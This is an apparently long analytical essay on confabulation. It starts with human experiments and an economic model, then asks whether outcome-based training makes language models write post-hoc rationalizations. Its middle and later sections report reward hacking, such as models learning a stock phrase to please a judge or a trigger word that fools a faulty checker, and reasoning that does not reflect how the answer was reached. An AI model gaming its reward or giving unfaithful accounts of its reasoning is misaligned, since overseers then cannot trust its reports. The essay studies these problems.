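If inventing a reason for a choice makes people more likely to choose the same way again, then giving reasons influences behaviour as well as describing it. The 2013 experiment looked for this effect in 40 people, who chose between pairs of faces, explained some of their choices, rated the faces and then chose again from the same pairs. They repeated their first choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, 56.6% of the time after a swap, and 43.8% of the time after a swap they had not noticed.

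Johansson and colleagues checked whether people came to like a face just because they had looked at it for longer. They gave other participants the rejected photograph for ten seconds without pretending that it was the chosen one. These participants repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had experienced a swap under comparable conditions. So the swapped group's false belief about which face they had chosen probably mattered. But everyone who experienced a swap also had to explain the choice, and Johansson and colleagues note that they could not separate the effect of the belief from that of the explanation.

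In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of accepting a false answer as one's own from the effect of explaining it. Participants used a tablet to mark their agreement with 12 political proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. One group only had to read the altered answers aloud and say what position each expressed. The other group also had to explain why they held that position. Both groups could correct an answer at any point, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

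When people accepted an altered answer, their opinion moved towards it. Estimates from the two experiments combined (372 people) imply that opinions immediately shifted by about 20 points among people who only acknowledged the answer and about 30 among those who explained it. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. In the first experiment, 41% of accepted altered answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the original opinion after a week, compared with 12% of unaltered answers.

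These figures suggest that defending a position does more to change a person's mind than believing one holds it. But the comparison includes only answers that people accepted, and the task may have affected which ones they accepted. In the second experiment, the people who had to explain corrected 55.6% of the altered answers, and the others corrected 45.7%. Perhaps having to explain prompted people with firm views to notice the change, so that the accepted answers in this group came from people whose views were easier to change. However, Strandberg and colleagues found that people's initial confidence did not predict how far their opinions shifted.

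Comparing all the altered answers avoids the problem, but it dilutes any effect by including the answers that people corrected. In this comparison, explaining added only about 3 points to the immediate shift, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who spoke for longer in defence of an answer they accepted also did not shift further. The evidence that giving reasons has its own effect is therefore suggestive but not strong.

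People can also be mistaken about a choice in the other direction, rejecting an outcome they had wanted. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people did this confidently if they reached the outcome through the wrong movement, and that this too changed their later preferences.

### Can an invented reason be useful?

People might benefit from making up reasons for their own behaviour. Cushman (2020) notes in *Rationalization is rational* that much behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social norms rather than from weighing beliefs and desires. These influences can still contain useful information, because evolution, culture or personal experience shaped them. But people cannot easily use that information in planning while it exists only as a tendency to act in a certain way.

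Suppose a hiker steps back from a dark gap between two rocks before having time to think, and then explains that there might have been a snake. The explanation is a rationalization, because no thought about snakes caused the step. But the belief that snakes hide in such gaps may be true, and it could help the hiker choose where to camp. In Cushman's account, people work out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible and then adopt them, which can improve later decisions even though those beliefs and desires didn't cause the action. Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which a computer infers from behaviour what goals would explain it.

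The argument depends on the behaviour containing useful information. The shoppers' preference for the stockings on the right contained no information about quality, because all the pairs were the same. A shopper who came to believe the right-hand pair had a finer weave would have been wrong.

Several commentators objected to Cushman's account. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020) argues that rationalizations are unlikely to help in many important areas of life, and that Cushman goes too far in claiming they are mostly right on average. According to *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020), a typical rationalization adds errors to the picture of the world that a person needs for planning. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions how well researchers have established the phenomenon. Another reply proposes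 that rationalization is useful mainly because it makes people more predictable and therefore more attractive as partners.

If Cushman's theory is right, people who practise rationalizing their actions should plan better afterwards, and people prevented from rationalizing should plan worse. Commentators pointed out that Cushman offered little direct evidence of either effect. So far, the theory explains how rationalization could be useful but doesn't show how often it is.

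### When someone judges past decisions

The economics paper *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) describes how people make later choices to justify earlier ones. In its example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. Seeing the game is worth $180 to him, and driving through the snow is as bad as losing $200. Compared with never having bought the ticket, he is $100 worse off if he stays at home and $120 worse off if he goes. He should therefore stay at home, but he goes in order to justify having bought the ticket.

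In the model, Bob chooses both an action and a story about his own preferences, called a rationale, to maximize

(1 − γ) × (real value) + γ × (value according to the story − best value he could have had according to the story).

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is how much Bob values feeling justified. The second bracket is at most zero, and equals zero when the story makes everything he did look like the best choice. Like someone with hindsight bias, he judges the purchase by what he knows now, including the snow.

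If Bob stays at home, no available story can make buying the ticket look right, so the best total he can get is −100. If he goes and persuades himself that the game is worth $300 to him, buying the ticket and driving through the snow were worth exactly what they cost. The second bracket is then zero, and the total is −120 × (1 − γ), which is better than −100 whenever γ is greater than 1/6.

The model also predicts when people will cut their losses. If the ticket had been free, Bob would have had no mistake to justify and would have stayed at home. He would also have stayed at home if the ticket had been free and he had lost $100 through an unexpected bill, because he would not have chosen that loss. If Bob had bought a financial option for $100 and could use it only by losing another $20, he would let it expire, because he cannot convince himself that he prefers having less money.

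Eyster and colleagues apply the same equations to an employee whose reward depends on past performance. The employer has a standard way of judging results, and γ represents how far the employee can replace it with another standard the employer would accept. A manager who approved a failing project may keep spending on it, because continuing fits the claim that the project is more valuable than it looks. If γ is zero, the employer ignores that claim, and the manager does best by choosing whatever is best from then on. In this model, judging past results distorts later decisions only if the employee can influence how those results are judged.

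The evidence for such effects is mixed. Eyster and colleagues describe research on corporate takeovers which found that an unexpected rise in cost, after a company had decided to buy, made it less willing to sell what it had bought. The effect was much weaker if the chief executive responsible for the purchase had left. In a laboratory experiment, people also let past costs influence them more when they had made the original investment themselves. But several other studies have found no effect of past costs on later decisions. Bob's $120 mistake is an illustration, and nobody has measured γ for him or for the manager.

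### What confabulation needs, and where reward comes in

The split-brain patient, the shoppers and the people holding the wrong photograph were all unaware of something that determined what they did or what they had to explain. When they were asked for a reason, they could easily find a plausible one. When no plausible reason is available, people often admit that they don't know. Nisbett and Wilson note that people who have remembered their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, except that it just came to them.

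These experiments did not test whether rewarding people for convincing reasons makes them confabulate more. Participants in the later choice-blindness experiments received cinema tickets for taking part, whatever they said, so people can evidently confabulate without being rewarded for good explanations.

The economic model connects reward to two of these conditions. An employer who judges past performance creates a demand for reasons, and the reasons the employer would accept determine which stories are worth adopting. The model does not require a hidden cause. The manager may know why the spending continues, in which case giving the employer a different reason is lying rather than confabulating. The takeover research fits the model's predictions about decisions, but it did not examine whether the executives believed their own explanations.

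## The argument that rewarding fit selects for rationalization

The manager in the economic model adopted a convenient story because the employer judged the story. A program that computes an outcome reward does not evaluate an AI model's reasoning, but some researchers argue that the reward still produces rationalization. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a right answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning derives it or only imitates a derivation. Training will then favour whichever kind of reasoning takes less computation or succeeds more reliably.

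The general argument has four premises:

1. The training signal depends on whether a response agrees with what turned out to be right.
2. Many explanations that agree with an outcome carry no information about new cases.
3. Training makes whatever earned reward more likely.
4. Nothing in the signal separates sound reasoning from luck.

The argument's conclusion is that training fills a model's stated reasoning with explanations that fit past outcomes and predict nothing. Each premise is close to true for a single response, but the argument often fails for the combined effect of the many thousands of responses used in training.

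### What has to fit the outcome

A writer who doesn't know the outcome can't build an explanation to fit it. A model that doesn't know whether the central bank cut rates, for example, has to commit to a forecast. If its explanation carries no information about the decision, the forecast will be right only as often as a guess, and the same will be true on the next question. A writer who already knows the result can always find an explanation that fits, just as one of the 1,024 coin rules always survives. Empty explanations can fit the outcome in both cases, but they are much easier to produce when the writer can see the answer.

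The signal also depends on the program that checks the answer, which can make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, and the most common causes of the errors were differences in language, formatting or notation. Tests of computer programs more often make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi add that what counts as an error depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive, even if the checker read the answer correctly.

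Even a perfect check of the answer does not show which part of the response deserves credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a 200-token solution that ends in a wrong answer. The reward does not identify which step failed. A common remedy is to use many samples, in the hope that good steps will appear more often in successful responses than in failed ones.

### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

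Suppose a model answers a question x by writing some reasoning z and then an answer a, and let J be the average reward it earns. The policy-gradient formula, which OpenAI's *Part 3* derives in an introduction to the subject, gives the direction in which training should change the model's internal numbers to increase J:

∇J = E[R · ∇ log p(z, a | x)]

R is the reward, E is the average over the responses the model might write, and ∇ describes how a quantity would change if each internal number increased slightly. Each response pushes the model towards writing that response again, in proportion to its reward. Because the model writes the reasoning and then the answer, the formula splits into two parts:

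∇J = E[R · ∇ log p(z | x)] + E[R · ∇ log p(a | x, z)]

The first part is the push on the reasoning, and the other is the push on the answer. If only the answer earns reward and the answer does not depend on the reasoning, then R does not depend on z either. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

E[R · ∇ log p(z | x)] = E[R] · E[∇ log p(z | x)] = E[R] · 0 = 0

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible texts must add up to 1, so training can't make every text more likely at once. In symbols, Σ p(z | x) ∇ log p(z | x) = Σ ∇p(z | x) = ∇1 = 0.

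The model's most common text collects reward most often, but this does not make it more likely on average. Suppose a model mentions the bank's habits in 80% of its responses and inflation in the other 20%, and 60% of its answers are right whichever it mentions. Suppose also that one internal number, the log-odds of mentioning habits, controls the choice. A rewarded response about habits raises this number by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 units, while a rewarded response about inflation lowers it by 0.8 units. Responses about habits earn reward four times as often, but each reward moves the number a quarter as far, so the average upward push of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096 equals the average downward push of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096.

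An outcome reward of this kind therefore selects neither for nor against rationalization, because a false account of how the model reached its answer earns the same reward as a true one. For training to favour the path that requires less computation, as Wang and colleagues claim, there must be an additional cause, such as a penalty for long responses.

The same result applies within a response. Suppose a model opens with "A cut looks likely", which fixes its forecast, and then writes six sentences of justification. If the model presents those sentences as the reasoning that led to the forecast, they are a post-hoc rationalization. The reward affects how likely the model is to write the opening, because a different opening would have led to a different forecast. But given that opening, the reward on average makes the six sentences neither more nor less likely.

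Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, generalize this result to any sequence of actions. They compare how often an agent takes an action overall with how often it took that action in cases that ended in a particular outcome. If the two rates are equal, the action was irrelevant to that outcome and should get no credit for it. A proof in OpenAI's *Extra Material* similarly shows that an action should get no credit for rewards that arrived before it.

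Only the direct push on the reasoning is zero. Training still pushes on the answer, which changes many of the parameters that also produce the reasoning. The reasoning may therefore shift as a side effect, in a direction this calculation does not predict.

Many practical training methods also depart from the simple formula by using clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, studied training in which a coin toss decides each reward, so the expected advantage of every response is zero. Clipping still made the models' output less varied. Some models improved at mathematics under coin-toss rewards, although researchers disagree about how often this happens and why. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random updates can reinforce useful behaviour that the model can already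 produce from the prompt. So a change in a model's stated reasoning after training is not by itself evidence that the new reasoning received more reward.

### How useless text can remain

The average push may be zero, but any real training run uses a limited number of responses. Suppose a model writes four responses to each question, two of which mention the bank's habits, and each response has a 60% chance of being right whatever it mentions. On about 31% of questions, the two responses about habits will do better than the other two by luck. On another 31% they will do worse, and on the rest the pairs will tie. Over 1,000 questions, the numbers of lucky and unlucky cases will typically differ by about 25, in either direction. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) makes the general point that actions with no causal effect on the reward can add noise to training.

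*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares training to natural selection among kinds of response. In its equations, a kind of response spreads if it gets more reward than average and becomes rarer if it gets less. If all kinds get the same reward, reward doesn't push their shares up or down, but chance can still shift them. A phrase can become common this way without ever being useful, just as a neutral genetic trait can spread through a small population.

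Useless text may also be left over from earlier in training, when it was useful. Suppose a model is learning to sort customer emails into urgent and ordinary. At first it does better when it writes "the customer mentions a deadline" before answering, so training makes that sentence more common. Later the model learns to recognize urgent emails directly from the prompt. The sentence no longer affects the answer, so on average, training stops making it more or less common, and the model may keep writing it.

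Some researchers call such leftovers vestigial reasoning, after organs that remain in an animal after losing their original function. Vestigial reasoning can be true. The customer may have mentioned a deadline, and the model may have used that fact even though it no longer needed to write it down. The text becomes a rationalization only if it says the answer came from something else.

However, an answer-only reward does favour misleading text in one kind of case. Suppose a labelling error makes the training program reward "urgent" for emails without a deadline. A model that writes about deadlines will tend to follow common sense and answer "not urgent", which earns nothing. If it writes "the tone of this message needs attention" instead, it can give either answer, and it may gradually learn the mistaken rule without stating it. The model then earns more reward by writing the vague sentence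 than the sensible one, even though tone has nothing to do with its answer.

This does not contradict the zero result, because the sentence about deadlines affected the answer by making it worse. An outcome reward can therefore select for a rationalization when the obvious honest reasoning makes the rewarded answer less likely. The example works only if the model finds the strange rule easier to follow than to state, because a model that wrote the rule down and followed it would do just as well.

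### When the reasoning earns reward itself

The calculation changes if part of the reward depends on the text. Let S(z) be a score for the reasoning, added to the reward for the answer. Even if the reasoning has no influence on the answer, training now includes the push

E[S(z) · ∇ log p(z | x)]

This is generally not zero, because the score differs between texts. In the earlier example, suppose a judge gives a bonus of 0.5 to every response that mentions the bank's habits. The average upward push becomes 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.176, while the downward push is still 0.096. The model will mention habits more and more often, even though doing so doesn't improve its forecasts.

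If the judge prefers explanations that sound convincing, the reward favours them whether or not they produced the answer. It would discourage rationalization only if the judge could tell which explanations were faithful, and readers usually cannot do that from the text alone.

Models trained against automated judges can learn wording that raises their reward without improving their reasoning. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a language model judge tended to approve responses that began with a stock phrase about reasoning. After training against this judge, 94.26% of the model's outputs had become "Thought Process:". In another experiment, which used a model that scores individual reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the responses were rephrased, so that part of the gain came from the wording of the steps rather than their logic.

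Even a minor rule about the text can encourage a model to write explanations that don't affect its forecasts. The 2025 forecasting system deducts reward for a missing explanation, but an explanation avoids the deduction whether or not it affects the forecast. A length penalty would tend to remove text that has no effect, but it would also remove useful steps if the penalty for including them exceeded the reward they added.

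### Telling sound reasoning from luck

If the reasoning does affect the answer, the outcome contains some information about the reasoning. In an invented example with yes-or-no questions, sound reasoning leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and storytelling, which sounds like reasoning but carries no information, does so 50% of the time. When the two are compared on one question, only the sound response is right with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and only the story is right with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In the other half of cases, both are right or both are wrong. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence of which response was better, but across many questions sound reasoning wins more often.

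Suppose developers have the model write many responses and keep only those that end in the right answer. Let y be the outcome, and let p(y | x, z) be the probability that reasoning z leads the model to answer y. The share of the kept responses that contain reasoning z is

p(z | x, y) = p(z | x) · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x)

The denominator is the same for every z, so

p(z | x, y) ∝ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

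How common a piece of reasoning is after selection depends on how common it was before and how often it leads to the right answer. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) treats reasoning as a hidden step between a question and its answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes a training method that proposes reasoning from p(z | x) and accepts it if the answer is correct, which is a way of sampling from p(z | x, y).

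If every kind of reasoning leads to the right answer equally often, p(y | x, z) is the same for all of them and selection leaves their shares unchanged, which agrees with the zero push. Otherwise, reasoning that succeeds more often than average becomes more common. *TreeHCA* (2026) uses the same relationship to train agents. When rewards are 0 or 1, comparing an action's frequency among successes with its overall frequency ranks actions by their expected reward.

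Now let sound reasoning and storytelling each start with half of the responses. After one round of selection, the share of sound reasoning is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 54.5%

If training reproduces these shares exactly and each round uses fresh questions, the odds in favour of sound reasoning grow by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 per round. After ten rounds they are 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.19 to 1, a share of about 86%. This is a calculation, not an experimental finding, and it assumes that the two success rates stay fixed and nothing else changes.

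The same calculation can favour storytelling. If stories led to the right answer 65% of the time, perhaps because they relied on a shortcut that happened to work on the training questions, the share of sound reasoning would fall from 50% to about 31% in ten rounds. Rewarding fit increases that share only if sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than stories do on the training questions.

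Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a similar result for training that compares responses to the same question. Let c be the share of responses with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. With a large group of responses, the average advantage is (1 − c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example of 60% and 50%, these are about +0.10 and −0.10.

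The theorem assumes that α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues accept that this can be false when a bias in the model happens to produce right answers. The assumption is also false if the model settles on its answer before it reasons, because correct and incorrect reasoning then lead to right answers equally often. The advantage is then zero, so the theorem doesn't show that training discourages rationalization.

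Wen and colleagues tested their view on mathematics problems by comparing a model before and after outcome-based training. They gave each version up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and used another language model to check the reasoning. The original model caught up with enough attempts when only the final answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on two recent sets of competition problems. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets and absent on a fifth set that included many physics questions.

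They also tracked a training run of their own. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the start, but after 180 steps many responses to the easier training questions still contained flawed reasoning, even though nearly all of the answers were right. The reward can do little to correct these flaws because when every response to a question is right, they all receive the same reward, including those with flawed reasoning. These results support the claim that outcome rewards can improve reasoning, but they concern whether the reasoning was correct, not whether it produced the answer.

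### What becomes common along the way

Selection works only on what the model already writes. If sound reasoning starts at 1% instead of 50%, ten rounds in the example above bring it only to about 6%. If it never appears, selection cannot create it, a limit that Rad and colleagues also find in their equations. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that, in practice, training on questions where correct solutions are rare in a model's output tends to reinforce the responses in which the model was already most confident, even if they are wrong.

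Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied which approaches became more common during training. In one task, the model had to reach a target number by adding and subtracting given numbers, such as making 9 from 1, 2, 3 and 7. They sorted its solutions into patterns and measured how often each succeeded. After training, the model used the more successful patterns more often, while each pattern's success rate often stayed about the same. They found similar shifts in long arithmetic and harder mathematics. We would expect this from the selection formula, although a language model did much of the sorting and its categories may not be exact.

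Chen and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, training can take a very long time to reach the best pattern if a fairly good one is much more common at first. The following calculation shows why. Sound reasoning again succeeds 60% of the time and storytelling 50%, but a third group, rambling responses that often run out of space before reaching an answer, succeeds only 20% of the time.

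| Rounds of selection | Sound reasoning | Storytelling | Rambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 55.3% | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

The share of storytelling grows at first because storytelling is better than rambling, and it shrinks only when the main competitor is sound reasoning. A researcher who stopped after four rounds would see the share rise from a quarter to two thirds and might conclude that outcome rewards select for storytelling, while one who ran twenty rounds might conclude that they select against it.

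Errors in the reward slow selection but do not necessarily reverse it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. One model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct, but another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions. Training did not make these solutions more common in any of three model families, because the tests still favoured correct solutions on average.

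Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than errors that affect all kinds of reasoning equally. The latter tend to average out, but a trigger that works nearly every time can earn more reward than honest reasoning. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a faulty checker accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems if the response contained the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half of the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

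### Why the questions should be fresh

The rise to 86% depends on using new questions in every round. Storytelling succeeds half the time on new questions because its earlier successes were luck. A repeated question has the same outcome, so a story that was right once will be right again.

Suppose a model gives 100 responses, half of them sound and half of them stories. In the first round, 30 sound responses and 25 stories reach the right answer. If the model learns these 55 responses so well that it repeats them whenever it gets the same questions, all of them will be right in every later round, and the share of sound reasoning will stay at 30/55, or 54.5%. Storytelling will then appear to work every time on the training questions, but it will still work only half of the time on new ones.

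Real models do not usually memorize every response after one round, so repeating questions would gradually weaken the selection of sound reasoning. The 2025 forecasting system avoids this problem by using each question only once.

A wrong explanation can also fit many new outcomes if they share a cause. Suppose a developer trains a model on decisions by ten central banks in the same month, and a global banking crisis leads them all to cut rates. The explanation that central banks always give in to political pressure for lower rates would be right ten times. Because the same crisis caused all ten cuts, they provide little more evidence for that explanation than one cut would. Selection works best when the outcomes are new and have different causes.

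### Ranking forecasts by which came closer

A preference signal can favour the worse forecast even if the questions are fresh. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and one response gives 70% while another gives 95%. The 95% forecast is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so it wins the comparison 70% of the time.

Its expected Brier score is nevertheless worse:

- For the 70% forecast: 0.7 × (0.70 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0)² = 0.21
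- For the 95% forecast: 0.7 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.2725

These figures are also calculated from an invented case. The 95% forecast's Brier score is 0.0875 better than the 70% forecast's when the event happens, which is often, but 0.4125 worse when it does not. A reward based on the Brier score would therefore favour the 70% forecast on average, but a ranking does not reflect the size of these differences. Ranking by Brier score would not change this, because squaring the distances does not change which forecast is closer.

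A forecast of 100% would also beat the 70% forecast in 70% of comparisons. Its expected Brier score would be 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Ranking teaches a model which side is more likely, since a forecast of 70% would beat one of 40% in 70% of comparisons. But when the true chance is more than half and both forecasts are at or above it, ranking favours the more extreme one.

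Direct preference optimization limits this effect by penalizing movement away from the original model. The setting β controls the strength of this penalty. In this example, the method's ideal solution multiplies the odds of the 95% response against the 70% response by (7/3)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the value Turtel and colleagues used in the Polymarket training, the factor is about 4,800. Training may stop long before it reaches that solution, and pairs from other questions also affect the model, so the factor shows which way training pushes the model but not how much overconfidence to expect.

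This pressure can also affect the reasoning. A response that gives 70% might mention that officials still sound cautious, while one that gives 95% might omit this. If omitting doubts leads the model to more extreme forecasts, the ranking will favour one-sided reasoning, even though the model never saw the outcome and nobody scored its text. Such reasoning may be a faithful account of how the model reached 95%, so the ranking selects for overconfidence but not necessarily for rationalization.

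## Explanations written with the answer in view

Developers sometimes show a model the answer, ask it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and train on the result. Checking the final answer then can't distinguish reasoning that derives the answer from reasoning made up to fit it, because both reach the correct answer. Developers use this method anyway because it supplies reasoning for questions the model cannot yet solve.

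### How STaR used the right answer

When Zelikman and colleagues developed STaR, training a model on reasoning usually meant paying people to write thousands of explanations. STaR needed only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. In each round, the model attempts every question, then retries the ones it got wrong, this time with the answer as a hint. The developers delete the hints and train a fresh copy of the original model on all the reasoning that reached the correct answer. This copy writes the reasoning for the next round. They stop when accuracy no longer improves.

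Without the hinted retries, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, the model never trains on the questions it fails, so progress eventually stops. They tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and measured its accuracy in per cent on everyday multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K):

| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
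| Answers only, no reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5 | 10.7 |

In arithmetic, rationalization helped most at the start of training. After one round, accuracy on sums of two-digit numbers rose from less than 1% to 32%. The model also learned sums of several lengths at once, whereas without rationalization it mostly learned them one length at a time.

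These gains don't show that the hinted reasoning was good. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization also raised the share of training questions used from 69.7% to 86.7%, adding questions the model had found hard. On GSM8K, it supplied only 0.5% of the questions, so it could hardly have changed much. Zelikman and colleagues tried to collect more correct answers without hints by making the model's responses more random, but this gave worse results than leaving rationalization out. More of the answers were right by luck, and the model learned from the bad reasoning behind them.

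Some of the hinted explanations gave no reason for the marked answer. For a question about where to find many radio studios, the marked answer was "large city", and the model's only argument was that radio studios broadcast radio programmes. Zelikman and colleagues write that such text "resembles template-matching more than reasoning". In some experiments they left hints in the training examples, and the model learned that the hinted answer was always right. For a question about where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model's explanation supported the airport, but its final answer was "train station", the marked answer.

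In theory, showing a model the answer does no harm if the model then writes explanations from p(z | x, y), which the selection formula gives as the distribution of reasoning that survives a check of the answer. Its explanations would then be like its successful attempts without the answer, but easier to collect. But a model given a hint writes whatever tends to follow a prompt with a hint in it, which may be text it would almost never write otherwise. STaR does not correct for the difference between this text and reasoning drawn from p(z | x, y).

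### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues set out to measure the difference using open-ended requests from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The "answer" in their experiments is therefore a full response rather than a number or a letter. They gave a model the request Q and the finished response A, and it generated reasoning R that led from Q to A.

Their first measure, lexical anchoring, is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning:

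A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · tf_A(w)

Here tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) count how often the word w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight. The sums exclude common function words and words already in the request.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the reasoning is to predict for a model that can see the answer. It uses entropy, H, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and rises as more tokens become plausible:

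A_traj = average over t of [H(next token | Q, R up to t) − H(next token | Q, A, R up to t)]

Peng and colleagues estimated this at five points in each text to save computation. Reasoning can score high without containing any of the answer's words if the answer still determines what comes next.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the opposite direction and measures how much the reasoning gives away about the answer. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, then

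A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

with any negative value counted as zero. For example, if ℓ is −2 before the model reads the reasoning and −1.5 afterwards, the score is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

None of these is a direct measure of rationalization. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that good reasoning should also score above zero on the last measure, because it makes its conclusion easier to predict. A comparison with reasoning that the same model writes without the answer is more informative, so they rescaled the scores to make the average for that reasoning 0. Higher scores, up to 100, mean more dependence on the answer.

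### Hiding the answer and outlining the steps

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer while it reasons. Peng and colleagues tried this with a plain instruction and with a stronger one that threatened severe punishment for any leak. They also tried a remedy of their own, in which the model writes an outline first. These are the rescaled scores for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model:

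| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer reduced word overlap slightly but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Daniel Wegner's finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. To avoid revealing an answer, a model may have to keep checking its words against that answer, which gives the answer more influence over what it writes.

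This explanation is speculative. Peng and colleagues list tests that could support it, such as checking whether the model attends more to the answer when it has to hide it, but leave them for later work. The increase was much smaller in a second model, Qwen3-8B, where trajectory anchoring rose from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and to 50.4 with the threats. An earlier version of their measure showed a similar increase that mostly disappeared after better calibration. The safer conclusion is that the instruction did not make the reasoning independent of the answer.

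In the outline method, the model first writes a list of steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result ("calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5"). The model can see the answer throughout, but the outline gives it something else to follow when it then writes the full reasoning. In a further version, Peng and colleagues trained a larger model to write this way and used its reasoning as training text.

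They then trained several models on 100,000 examples of each kind. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
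| Hide the answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Outline | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Outline, from the trained larger model | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on the AIME before any of this training, so training on every kind of answer-visible text made it much worse at competition mathematics. The best outline version recovered only about 30% of the loss. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between writing with an answer and reasoning without one, but they also note that the training requests contained little competition mathematics. Training on unrelated material might have caused some of the loss even if the reasoning had been written without the answer in view.

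A smaller comparison, with 16,000 requests, did include answer-blind reasoning. Keeping the best of three answer-blind attempts scored 46.7 on ArenaHard, compared with 44.0 for answer-visible reasoning with no special instruction. The outline method scored 48.2, and 55.1 with the trained larger model. Part of that last gain may come from the larger model having learned from a stronger model's reasoning. Still, the outline result suggests that a model that sees the answer can produce training text at least as useful as its answer-blind reasoning.

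### Teachers that see the solution

Another approach is to judge an explanation by whether it helps someone else. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a "teacher" model that receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. A second model, the student, then reads the problem and the explanation. The teacher's reward is

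reward = U − 3D

U is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the solution's tokens after reading the explanation, plus a small term for the least likely token. D penalizes steps that make sense only to someone who knows the solution. At each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's next-token probabilities, given the solution, with the student's, given only the problem and the explanation so far. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, plus a small term for the largest divergence. It is closely related to trajectory anchoring, but is used here as part of a reward.

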